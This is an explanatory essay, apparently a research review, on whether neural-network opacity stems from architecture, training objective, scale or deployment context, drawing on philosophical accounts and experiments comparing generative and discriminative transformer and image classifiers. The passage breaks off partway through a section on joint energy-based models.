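# Where the opacity of neural networks comes from: architecture, training objective, scale or deployment

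## What opacity means and what could cause it

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task, such as filtering mail or translating a sentence, from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Programmers write a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training process sets the numbers. People often call such programs black boxes because an engineer who can read every number in a network may still be unable to say why one input led to one output. Philosophers of science call this opacity, meaning that a person lacks the knowledge needed to understand why a system gives its outputs. Opacity is always relative to a person and a question, so the same network can be opaque to a loan applicant and fairly clear to the bank's engineers.

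Writers disagree about whether opacity comes from the networks' architecture, their training objective, their size, or the secrecy of the companies that run them. The cause matters because it affects which remedies would work. Requiring companies to disclose more would do little about opacity caused by size, and building smaller networks wouldn't help outsiders if companies still kept them secret.

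### Units, layers and training

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and another number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

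Here is a network small enough to take in at a glance. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The hidden unit h₁ counts the inputs that are on. The hidden unit h₂ is zero unless both inputs are on, and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. Inputs 1 and 0 give h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1; inputs 1 and 1 give h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 0. The network has nine parameters, two of them zero, and this arithmetic fully explains its outputs. Large language models do much the same kind of arithmetic with billions of parameters.

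Training adjusts a network's parameters, which start out random, to lower (or raise) a quantity called the training objective. For a network that assigns labels, the objective is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Its value is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.30 when p = 0.1. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network, computes the objective, uses calculus to find which way to move each parameter to improve it, and moves them all a small step that way. It then repeats this with the next batch, and nobody decides at any stage what a hidden unit should stand for.

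### How a transformer processes a sequence

The transformer is the design behind most current language models. A program splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers set during training. The network also uses each token's position, because otherwise it would process "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically.

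Attention layers then move information between positions. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three further vectors by multiplying with matrices of parameters: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Position i then receives the weighted sum of the values from all positions, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. For example, if the scaled comparison for "bank" in the phrase "the river bank" is 2 with "river" and 0 with both "the" and "bank" itself, the weight on "river" is e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or about 0.79. Most of what the position of "bank" receives therefore comes from "river". In networks that generate text from left to right, designers block every comparison with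 a later position.

A feedforward layer follows. It processes each position separately and works like the exclusive-or network, but with far more hidden units. The network adds each layer's output to that layer's input, and repeats the pair of layers many times. At the end, it multiplies a final vector by one more matrix to get raw scores, called logits. The same exponential formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the last matrix has two rows, the scores can stand for "spam" and "not spam". If it has a row for every token in the vocabulary, they can stand for the candidates for the next word. The rest of the architecture can stay the same, so calling a network a "transformer" doesn't specify what people trained it to do.

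Anyone who has the parameters can inspect all these numbers, but there are a great many of them. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a single attention computation produces up to a million weights, and a layer usually runs several such computations in parallel.

### Modelling the label and modelling the input

A discriminative model estimates the probability of a label y given an input x, written p(y|x). A generative model estimates the distribution of the inputs, p(x), or the joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x,y).

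Spam filtering illustrates the difference between discriminative and generative models. Suppose 20 mails out of 100 contain the word "prize" and 18 of those are spam, while 12 of the other 80 are spam. A discriminative model needs two numbers, p(spam | prize) = 0.90 and p(spam | no prize) = 0.15. A generative model of mails and labels together needs the whole table: 0.18 for spam with "prize", 0.02 for legitimate mail with "prize", 0.12 for spam without it and 0.68 for legitimate mail without it. The table can be used to generate new mails by sampling, and also to calculate the label probabilities, since p(y|x) = p(x,y) / p(x), and 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.90. But the table can't be recovered from 0.90 and 0.15 alone, because those numbers are the same whether one mail in a thousand contains "prize" or every second mail does.

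For a text of n tokens, a generative model expresses the probability as a product, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), and a network that predicts the next token learns each factor. Learning a factor resembles a labelling task in which the vocabulary supplies the labels, and the loss is the same −log p. The model is generative because the factors multiply to give a probability for the whole text. The distinction between generative and labelling models is therefore clear in the formulas but less clear in what the network does at each step.

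### Four factors and two more that people confuse with them

A network's architecture is the plan, fixed before training, that sets the kinds of layers, their number and width, and how they connect. The training objective is the quantity that training maximises or minimises. Scale covers the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Deployment context means who runs a model, what surrounds it, who may inspect it and what people use its outputs for.

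The content of the training data and the training procedure belong to none of these four, although people tend to group them with the objective under "how it was trained". The objective defines what counts as a better output, the data supply the examples, and the procedure includes the random starting parameters, the order of the batches and when training stops. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, distinguish the training sample, the training engine (the procedures by which the system learns) and the learned model, and show that each can be opaque for its own reasons. The sample may be secret or too big to check, or the system may have learned on the open web, where nobody can reconstruct afterwards which data influenced it.

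The separation matters for any experiment. A researcher who trains one network to label emails and another to write them has changed the objective and very likely the data too, from labelled emails to a much larger set of unlabelled ones. If the second network is harder to understand, either change could be responsible.

### Opaque to whom, and for what question

Much of the philosophical debate starts from a definition developed for computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque relative to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Relevance varies from person to person, so one mathematician may have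 to check a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to be relevant. Humphreys argues that opacity of this kind could disappear between model and application if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate. He attributes the opacity to computations that are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow, an explanation that comes closest to scale among the four factors.

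Whether a system seems opaque depends on a person's purpose as much as on their ability. Computer scientists tend to treat neural networks as inherently opaque and short lists of rules as inherently transparent. Facchini and Termine think this is because computer scientists mostly want to check how a system works and whether it is reliable. They point out that researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could do the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a simple decision tree equally useless, since neither describes the mechanism in the cell.

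Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank refuses somebody a credit card and will not say why, although it could find out. It is "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know either, and "deep" when no analyst could find out. Shallow opacity comes from the deployment context. Müller attributes standard opacity to machine learning in general, but adds that the problem is worse where training involves less supervision, because the system may then find patterns that nobody was looking for and nobody can explain. Learning without labels is close to modelling p(x), so this is one of the few places in the philosophical literature where the training objective is treated as a possible cause of opacity. Müller does not compare networks to support this claim.

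*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's older division of opacity into three forms: corporate or state secrecy, lack of technical skill, and scale and complexity. Secrecy belongs to deployment context, and complexity belongs mainly to scale and partly to architecture. Lack of skill fits none of the four factors, since a good programming course would reduce it without changing the network. The paper is mainly about a separate question, whether scientists can rely on an opaque method when other methods check its results.

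### Which part remains unknown

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel rebuts Humphreys's appeal to speed by pointing out that anyone can examine the record of a fast calculation afterwards. The obstacle is length, because checking a long program line by line could take longer than a human lifetime. Even a completed check would not show how the steps work together to produce the result.

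Creel therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of them without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code will not reveal that this has happened.

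Creel notes that in a modest neural network, one can trace every unit's response to an image and so predict the label. This tracing does not explain why the pattern of responses sorts images correctly, or how much each unit contributed. The gap is functional, because people know the algorithm used to train the network but not the algorithm it learned. Creel attributes this gap to scale, meaning the large number of tiny, simple units, and to several features of modern architecture, including more layers and a mixture of unit types. Her list, which follows the philosopher Cameron Buckner, also includes sparse connections between units. An experiment can test whether sparseness makes a network harder to understand. Failures of run transparency come instead from the data and the deployment context.

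People design a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody designs the algorithm that training leaves in the parameters. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) rejects the claim that neural networks are black boxes, on the grounds that people designed and built them and so know their mechanism and what they are for. This is right about the architecture and training procedure, but a person who asks why a network refused one loan and granted another is asking about the learned algorithm.

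Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses this distinction to argue that many current methods for explaining networks leave the learned structure largely unresolved. How a network learns is mostly a question about the training procedure. Architecture, objective, scale and data jointly determine what it has learned, so Boge's distinction alone does not single out any one of them as the source of opacity.

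Anders Søgaard's account of opacity is more useful for finding causes because it includes a test. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. To test whether a property causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a model that people agree is clear, such as a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and asks whether the model is still clear. A flowchart with a million nested questions is not clear, so size is enough to cause inference-opacity. Continuous numbers, nonlinear functions and hidden quantities without a ready-made meaning do not make a model opaque as long as it stays small. Training in batches whose order affects the outcome is enough to cause training-opacity, even in a network with two parameters.

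Søgaard argues that a network's training history as such makes no difference to its inference-opacity. A random draw of parameters could, by enormous luck, produce exactly the same network as months of training, and the two would be equally hard to read. So a training objective can make a network harder to read only by leading training to different parameters.

The test relies on thought experiments about what people would find clear, with no measurements of actual readers. It also shows only that a clear model becomes opaque when it is made large enough, not that any feasible reduction in size would make an opaque model clear. Søgaard is aware that a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 after losing 95% of them.

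### What stands in the way

*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight barriers that keep a person from understanding a system, and sorts them into three groups. Two are architectural (complexity and foreign representation), three are analytical (missing skills, tools and resources), and the remaining three are socio-technical. The paper's "architectural" group is broader than architecture as defined above because it includes the number of parts. The paper does not sort the barriers by the four factors, so the right-hand column gives the nearest match for each.

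| Barrier | Example | Nearest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Millions of parameters that interact in nonlinear ways | Scale, architecture |
| Foreign representation | A network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people | Training objective, together with the data |
| Missing skills and background knowledge | Explanation methods suit computer scientists and baffle patients | None: the person |
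| Missing tools | Nobody has yet built the method that would show what is going on | None: the state of research |
| Lacking resources | An analysis costs too much time, money or computing power | Scale, in part |
| Epistemic dependence | A programmer relies on a colleague's code without being able to judge it | Deployment context |
| Lost knowledge | The last people who understand an old COBOL program retire | Deployment context |
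| Intentional concealment | A company protects a trade secret | Deployment context |

Arguments about the causes of opacity usually pay too little attention to missing tools. A better method for looking inside networks would reduce opacity even if architecture, objective, scale and deployment stayed the same. Comparing an old network studied with old tools to a new one studied with new tools therefore gives very weak evidence about the networks themselves.

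A network's representations can be foreign to people to two degrees. In the milder case, the network may spread a familiar concept such as "tree" over many units. Only the format is strange, and a good mapping from units to concepts solves the problem. In the more serious case, the network may respond to subtle regularities for which people have no concept. Mann and colleagues suggest that people might then have to coin new words or settle for an approximation.

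### What it means to attribute opacity to a factor

The statement "this network is opaque because of its scale" means that if the network had been smaller and everything else had stayed the same, the same person would have found it easier to understand. "Easier" needs a measure, such as the share of units that people can name after seeing what activates them, or how well people predict the next output. Interpretability is how well people can understand a network's internals by such a measure, so a figure for it means little unless the measure is stated.

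It is hard to change one possible cause of opacity while keeping everything else fixed. Making a network smaller, for example, usually makes it perform worse, so the experimenter ends up comparing a clear model that performs poorly with an opaque one that performs well. The two can be matched for size or for performance, but often not for both.

Even a perfect experiment may not show how much each factor contributes to opacity. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers train four networks, one for each combination of size (small or large) and connectivity (dense or sparse). A dense network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, while a sparse network lacks most of those connections. The researchers then measure the share of units that people can name.

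| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 70% |
| Large | 75% | 20% |

Density lowers the score by 10 points in the small network (80 to 70) and by 55 in the large one (75 to 20). The large, dense network scores 60 points below the small, sparse one, and how that loss is divided between density and size depends on which change is made first. Making the network dense first attributes 10 points to density and 50 to size, while making it large first attributes 5 to size and 55 to density. Both calculations are correct, so density's share of the loss can be either a sixth or eleven twelfths.

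The reason is that density alone accounts for 10 points and size alone for 5, while the other 45 appear only when the network is both large and dense. Splitting those 45 evenly gives density 32.5 points and size 27.5, but the even split is only a bookkeeping rule, and no two networks in the table differ by either number. So neither factor has a fixed share of the total.

The table supports narrower statements, each tied to a setting. Making the large, dense network sparse would reduce opacity enormously, and making it small would reduce it almost as much. Making the small, dense network sparse would reduce it very little. Two laboratories could therefore draw different conclusions from sound data. One that had only the two large networks would report that density is the source of opacity, and one that had only the two dense networks would report that size is.

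Søgaard's test, which adds one property at a time to a clear model, would start in the top left corner and show that neither property alone makes the model much less clear. Starting in the bottom right corner and removing one property at a time would show that both matter a great deal. Deployment context can combine with the other factors in the same way. If a company publishes the parameters of a network nobody can read, it removes one barrier, but outsiders understand the network about as little as before.

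The choice of measure can also affect the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small, dense network has 1,000 units, of which people can name 700, and the large, dense one has 10,000, of which they can name 2,000. The share of units people can name falls from 70% to 20%, but the number nearly triples. An engineer looking for the unit for one particular concept may well prefer the large network. An auditor who has to make sure that nothing important goes unnoticed has 300 unnamed units to worry about in the small network and 8,000 in the large one.

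## One transformer trained to classify text and to generate it

Transformers that classify text and transformers that generate it can be built from the same layers. If the architecture makes generative AI opaque, it should also make a spam filter built from those layers opaque.

### How the design spread

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translation. Its encoder turned the source sentence into vectors, and each position in the sentence could attend to every other. Its decoder produced the translation token by token, and each position could attend only to earlier ones and to the encoder's vectors. Other teams soon used the encoder and decoder separately. OpenAI's GPT (2018) was a decoder that predicted the next token. Google's BERT (2018) was an encoder that filled in hidden words, and people usually trained it further to label texts. According to *Agentic Large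 Language Models* (2026), modern models usually use only one of the two because encoders turned out to be better at classifying text and decoders at writing it.

A transformer can also process images if they are first turned into sequences. OpenAI's image GPT (2020) predicted images pixel by pixel, and its internal vectors also proved useful for classifying them. Google's vision transformer (2020) cut each image into square patches, treated the patches as tokens and output a label. Diffusion transformers (2023) use much the same layers to generate images. The training program adds noise to images and the network learns to remove it, so it can later turn pure noise into a new image.

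*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared matched pairs of encoders and decoders, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of text. Each pair has the same number of layers, the same widths and the same training data. The two models differ in their objective (restoring hidden tokens or predicting the next one) and in whether a position may attend to later positions. The encoders did better at classifying and the decoders at generating, and further training did not easily remove this advantage. A finished decoder with 1 billion parameters was trained on another 50 billion tokens to restore hidden tokens, and it still did worse than a 400-million-parameter encoder at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

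### Five ways to get a label

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked in *Generative or Discriminative?* which kind of training makes the best text classifier. They trained transformers from scratch in five ways, four of which involve learning to predict the text itself.

The *encoder classifier* is the ordinary discriminative model, whose last matrix has one row per label. Training minimises −log p(y|X), so representing features of the text that don't help predict the label does not lower this loss.

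The *masked language model* learns to restore the 15% of tokens that the training program hides. Its objective is the sum of −log p(xⱼ | the other tokens) over the hidden positions. To classify a text, the researchers append "The label is" and a hidden token, then compare the network's probabilities for the possible label words at the hidden position.

The *label-first autoregressive model* predicts each token from the label and the tokens before it, and is trained to minimize −Σ log p(xⱼ | y, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁). It learns what positive and negative reviews each look like. To classify a review, the researchers run it through the network once after each possible label and choose the label that makes the text most probable. Suppose that after "positive" the network gives "great" a probability of 0.02 and then "fun" 0.10, while after "negative" it gives them 0.004 and 0.05. The review "great fun"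 then has a probability of 0.002 under "positive" and 0.0002 under "negative". If both labels are equally common, the probability that the review is positive is 0.002 / 0.0022, or about 0.91.

The *label-last autoregressive model* predicts the text, then the label as one more token, so it can classify a text in a single pass. Kasa and colleagues call it "pseudo-generative" because it has no explicit p(X|y). But p(X) · p(y|X) equals p(X,y), so it models texts and labels together as completely as the label-first version does.

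The *text diffusion model* learns to undo a process that gradually replaces all the tokens with masks. Its objective is an upper bound on −log p(x), up to a constant. It can generate text by starting from a fully masked sequence, and it classifies text by filling in a masked label.

| Version | A position can attend to | Final scores cover | Where the label goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifier | All positions | The labels | Outside the text |
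| Masked language model | All positions | The vocabulary | After the text, hidden |
| Autoregressive, label first | Earlier positions | The vocabulary | Before the text |
| Autoregressive, label last | Earlier positions | The vocabulary | After the text |
| Text diffusion | All positions | The vocabulary | After the text, hidden |

The models have the same layers, but their overall architectures are only roughly the same. The encoder and the masked model use BERT's design, with about 110 million parameters at full size. The autoregressive models use GPT-2's, with 137 million, and the diffusion model has about 160 million because it needs extra inputs for the noise level. Enlarging the encoder and the masked model to 160 million made no difference to their performance. The encoder went through its data 30 times during training, and the masked model 200 times. The cleanest comparison is between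 the two autoregressive models, which differ in little besides the position of the label.

Writers disagree about which of these models are generative. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, states that encoder-only models like BERT are not generative. Kasa and colleagues count the masked model as generative because its objective approximates a probability for the whole text.

### Two regimes, sometimes

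The standard expectation about such comparisons comes from Ng and Jordan (2001). *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* compared naive Bayes, a simple generative model, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Both models add up one weight per feature, and they differ only in how they set the weights.

Naive Bayes sets each weight from a separate count. In the spam example above, 18 of 30 spam mails and 2 of 70 legitimate ones contain "prize", so the word is 21 times as common in spam. Multiplying the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 21 gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90, which is correct. If "winner" appears in exactly the same mails, naive Bayes multiplies by 21 again and gets 189 to 1, or about 0.995, although the true share of spam among them is still 0.90. Logistic regression sets all the weights together and can count the pair of words once.

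Naive Bayes counts each feature separately, which leads to errors that more data can't fix, but its estimates stabilize quickly. Ng and Jordan proved that, under certain conditions on the data, it gets close to its best performance after a number of examples proportional to log n, where n is the number of features. Logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. They therefore predicted that naive Bayes, the generative model, would do better when data are scarce, and that logistic regression, the discriminative model, would overtake it when data are plentiful. Their experiments on 15 datasets often showed this pattern.

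Both methods produce a list of weights that a person can read, and the naive Bayes weights are arguably easier to explain, since each depends on a single word. Learning p(x,y) instead of p(y|x) is therefore not enough to make a model opaque.

Kasa and colleagues looked for the two regimes in transformers. They used nine public datasets, including film reviews, news articles and tweets, and trained on 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 examples and on the full data. The networks had 1, 6 or 12 layers. With five kinds of training and three random seeds, this made 2,835 runs. They scored each run by weighted F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

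With one layer, every version was close to guessing when data were scarce, and only the encoder classifier improved much with more data. The generative models had no advantage at any training-set size. With six layers, the classical pattern appeared, with the diffusion model best on all the datasets when data were scarce and the encoder overtaking it as data grew. With 12 layers, the diffusion and label-first models beat the encoder on small training sets, as Ng and Jordan would have predicted, but the masked model was best on all nine datasets when trained on the full data. The paper's explanation is that learning to predict the text as well as the label leads a large network to solutions that generalise better. This may be right, though the masked model's much longer training could account for some of its lead.

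The label-first model generally did better than the label-last model on small training sets, and varied less from run to run, but the label-last model generally did better on large ones.

The researchers also tested how the classifiers coped with damaged text, by finding how much damage it took to cut the score by a tenth. For the 12-layer networks trained on full data, the figures were:

| Version | Tokens removed | Tokens replaced at random |
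|---|---|---|
| Encoder classifier | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Autoregressive, label first | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Autoregressive, label last | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |

In each column, the most and least robust versions are both generative, so you can't infer much about a model's robustness from the fact that it is generative. Diffusion probably does well because the model is trained to repair damaged text.

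A classifier is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right, so about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The encoder was well calibrated with any amount of data, while the masked model needed a lot. The diffusion model couldn't be scored because its type of noise produces yes-or-no outputs without usable probabilities. Bigger networks were no better calibrated than small ones and were sometimes worse.

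### Image generators as classifiers

The label-first trick also works for images. It needs a separate calculation for every class, but it is worth using because ordinary classifiers tend to learn shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. The training data contains very few blond men, so a classifier can do well on average by using sex as a clue, but then fail on blond men.

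Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five benchmarks that penalise shortcuts. They measured accuracy either on the group of examples where it was lowest or on data from a new source, depending on the benchmark. The generative classifiers beat the standard ones on all five. On two sets of photographs, CelebA and Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.5% to 69.4% and from 32.2% to 79.4% respectively.

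The image results provide little evidence about the transformer, however. The generator was a 395-million-parameter diffusion model built on a design called a U-Net, and it was compared with ResNets, an older type of image classifier. The smallest ResNet had 26 million parameters, and larger ones did no better. An experiment on text was much better controlled. The researchers trained one autoregressive transformer in three ways to recognise toxic comments, keeping its architecture and parameter count fixed.

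| Training objective | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label only, p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Text, then label, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Label, then text, p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to generate the comments made almost no difference as long as the label came last. Putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points but lowered overall accuracy by 12. So two generative models with the same architecture can differ far more from each other than one of them does from a plain classifier. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training signal: once a shortcut gives the right label for most examples, a discriminative network has little error left to learn from, while a network that has to predict every word from the label always has more.

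The generative method lost this advantage in a simplified setting with artificial data when the researchers made the genuinely relevant feature noisier.

In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) came closer to holding the architecture fixed for images. Except for one joint energy-based model, their networks were all transformers of similar design and size, with 256 tokens per image. Their own classifier used RandAR, a transformer that can generate an image's tokens in any order. To classify an image, they ran its tokens through the network in 20 random orders after each possible class label, and averaged each label's log-probabilities over the orders.

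Averaging over several orders raised accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. A version trained on random orders scored 67.0% with one order and 76.9% with 20, while a version that always went row by row scored 70.1%. After further improvements to the training, the largest RandAR reached 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a diffusion transformer and 82.7% for DINOv2, a leading discriminative network. It was more accurate than DINOv2 on sketches (45.9% to 35.4%) but less accurate on a set of unusually difficult photographs (23.3% to 34.5%).

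These researchers also repeated some of the shortcut tests using transformers for both the discriminative and the generative classifiers. On CelebA, the larger discriminative transformer scored 35.9% on the worst group and the larger RandAR 63.9%. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, RandAR scored 76.3%, against 53.8% for the discriminative transformer. But the diffusion transformer scored 52.5% and the row-by-row version 50.1%, no better than the discriminative transformer. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for their diffusion model over ResNets. Some of that advantage may therefore have come from the U-Net or its training rather than from the model being generative.

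### Is the transformer to blame?

*The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) attributes the opacity of generative AI to its complex transformer-based architectures, as does Dehghani's master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2025). The claim could mean two things.

The transformer architecture can't explain why generative AI would be more opaque than other AI if the other AI includes BERT and the vision transformer. Those models only classify, but they have the same kinds of layers as transformers that generate. Generators also don't have to be transformers, and some use a U-Net instead.

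If anything, the one architectural feature that sets text generators apart makes them slightly easier to trace. In a decoder, later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so a person who wants to know what influenced the vector at position 10 can ignore everything after it. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an attention computation in a decoder has 500,500 weights instead of an encoder's million, which is still far too many for a person to inspect.

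The claim could also mean that transformers are harder to understand than other neural networks, whatever people use them for. This may be true, but the experiments above don't test it, because they measured accuracy, calibration and robustness, not how well anyone understood the networks. Other writers don't single out transformers. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes any system based on neural networks as opaque, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) describes deep learning in general that way. Even Jarzębowicz and colleagues say elsewhere in their review that other kinds of machine learning have the same problems with explainability.

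Sometimes the disagreement is about what people compare generative AI with. *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review for information-systems researchers, describes it as significantly less transparent than symbolic models, the older kind of AI that follows explicit rules. A neural spam filter would also be less transparent than symbolic models.

### Long outputs and unreadable networks

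A better argument for treating generative AI as a special case is that its outputs are open-ended. Schneider (2024) notes in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* that a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single bit, while a generated text or image typically has thousands to millions of bits. A generated text involves a great many decisions to explain, where a label involves one, and a reader may ask about its tone, facts or style. Dehghani argues similarly that a choice between "cat" and "dog" is bounded in a way that a paragraph isn't.

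This is correct about outputs, but RandAR shows why it shouldn't be extended to networks. When the model classifies an ImageNet picture, it selects one of 1,000 classes, which is about 10 bits. When it generates a picture, it selects 256 tokens from a list of 16,384, which is 14 bits each and 3,584 in all. The output is some 360 times as large, but the parameters are the same, and so is whatever makes them hard to read. A person can just ask more questions about the larger output.

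Explaining why a text generator wrote "Paris" after "The capital of France is" is much like explaining why a classifier chose "spam". A 500-word answer raises hundreds of these questions, as well as some that can't be answered by examining any single step, such as why the whole answer is so evasive. An explanation of the whole answer has to leave most things out, so Schneider suggests letting users choose which aspects they want explained.

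Schneider also says generative AI is hard to explain because companies don't give outsiders access to their models, and because the models and their training data are enormous. These reasons have even less to do with generating, since they would apply equally to a classifier that was as large and as secret.

In one respect, a generative classifier is easier to explain than an ordinary one. Its score for a label is a product of one probability per token, so anyone can see how much each token contributed. In the review "great fun", "great" favoured "positive" by 5 to 1 and "fun" by 2 to 1, so together they favoured it by 10 to 1. An encoder classifier mixes the whole text into one vector before it scores the labels, so its scores can't be broken down this way. Sudakov and colleagues used the breakdown to map the parts of a picture that favoured the correct class over a wrong one. The maps picked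 out a few parts of the object when they used a single token order, and showed its whole shape more clearly when they used 20.

But the maps show where the evidence is, not why the network treats it as evidence. They were also less informative when the two classes looked alike, as with similar breeds of dog. With 1,000 classes and 20 orders, the breakdown requires scoring 20,000 sequences to classify one picture, so there is much more calculation to trace than in a network that outputs the label directly.

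A generative classifier can also produce examples of what it has learned, which Li and colleagues call a built-in method of interpretability. As training on CelebA continued, images generated from the same starting noise came to show blond men. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was relying less on the link between hair colour and sex.

Their own paper contains a good reason for caution. Take a generative classifier p(x|y) and mix it with any distribution q(x) that ignores the label:

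p̃(x|y) = λ p(x|y) + (1 − λ) q(x)

The added term is the same for every label, so if all labels are equally common, the new model classifies every input as the old one did. But with λ = 0.01, 99 out of 100 generated images come from q and can show anything. The paper concludes that a classifier may be accurate even if its samples are poor. The features in q don't affect the choice of label, which also seems to undermine the paper's remark that if a feature appears in the samples, the classifier must use it.

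Learning to generate could still make the network itself harder to understand in one way. A network that has to predict every word of a comment must store far more about comments than one that can get by on a few telltale words, and more stored knowledge could mean more to disentangle. But the effect could also go the other way, since a network may represent the important features more cleanly when it can't rely on shortcuts. The toxicity experiment shows that the objective can change what a network of fixed design relies on, but not whether people would find the result harder to understand. To find out, someone would have to look inside matched networks and measure how much people can understand of what they find.

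## One image network trained to classify, to generate, or both

Researchers can also use an image classifier's logits to score how probable the image itself is, so they can train the same network to classify, to generate, or to do both, without adding or removing a layer. Comparing the resulting models controls for architecture much better than comparing a U-Net that generates with a ResNet that classifies.

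### A generative model made from logits

Write f(x)[y] for the logit that a network gives to label y when its input is the image x. The exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities, called the softmax, is then:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σₖ exp(f(x)[k])

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, used the same logits to define a joint probability of images and labels:

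p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(f(x)[y]) over all labels and all possible images, so that the probabilities add up to one. Summing over the labels gives the probability of the image alone:

p(x) = Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]) / Z

Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) gives p(y|x). Z cancels, leaving the softmax, so the label probabilities are the same as before. Grathwohl and colleagues call a network used this way a joint energy-based model. The energy of an image is −log Σₖ exp(f(x)[k]), which is low when p(x) is high.

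Nobody can compute Z for real photographs, because there are too many possible images, but Z is easy to compute in a toy world with only two images, A and B, and two labels, "cat" and "dog".

| | Logits (cat, dog) | Sum of exponentials | p(cat\|x) | p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2, 0 | 8.39 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Image B | 0, 1 | 3.72 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| *After adding 2 to both of B's logits:* | | | | |
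| Image A | 2, 0 | 8.39 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Image B | 2, 3 | 27.47 | 0.27 | 0.77 |

Adding 2 to both of B's logits multiplies their exponentials by e², or about 7.4. The probability that B shows a cat stays at 0.27, but p(B) rises from 0.31 to 0.77. Adding 2 to A's logits as well would multiply Z by the same factor and restore the old values, so a shift changes p(A) and p(B) only if it differs between the images.

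Ordinary training does not determine this shift, because the loss −log p(y|x) is the same with or without it. So although every classifier defines some p(x), nothing in its training makes that p(x) resemble the real distribution of images.

### Adding the generative term

Grathwohl and colleagues trained the network for both tasks by maximising log p(x,y), which equals log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. Maximising the second raises the sum of exponentials for real images and lowers it for images the model currently makes probable. To find such images, the training program starts from noise or an earlier sample and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises p(x), adding a little random noise each time. It takes 20 of these steps per parameter update.

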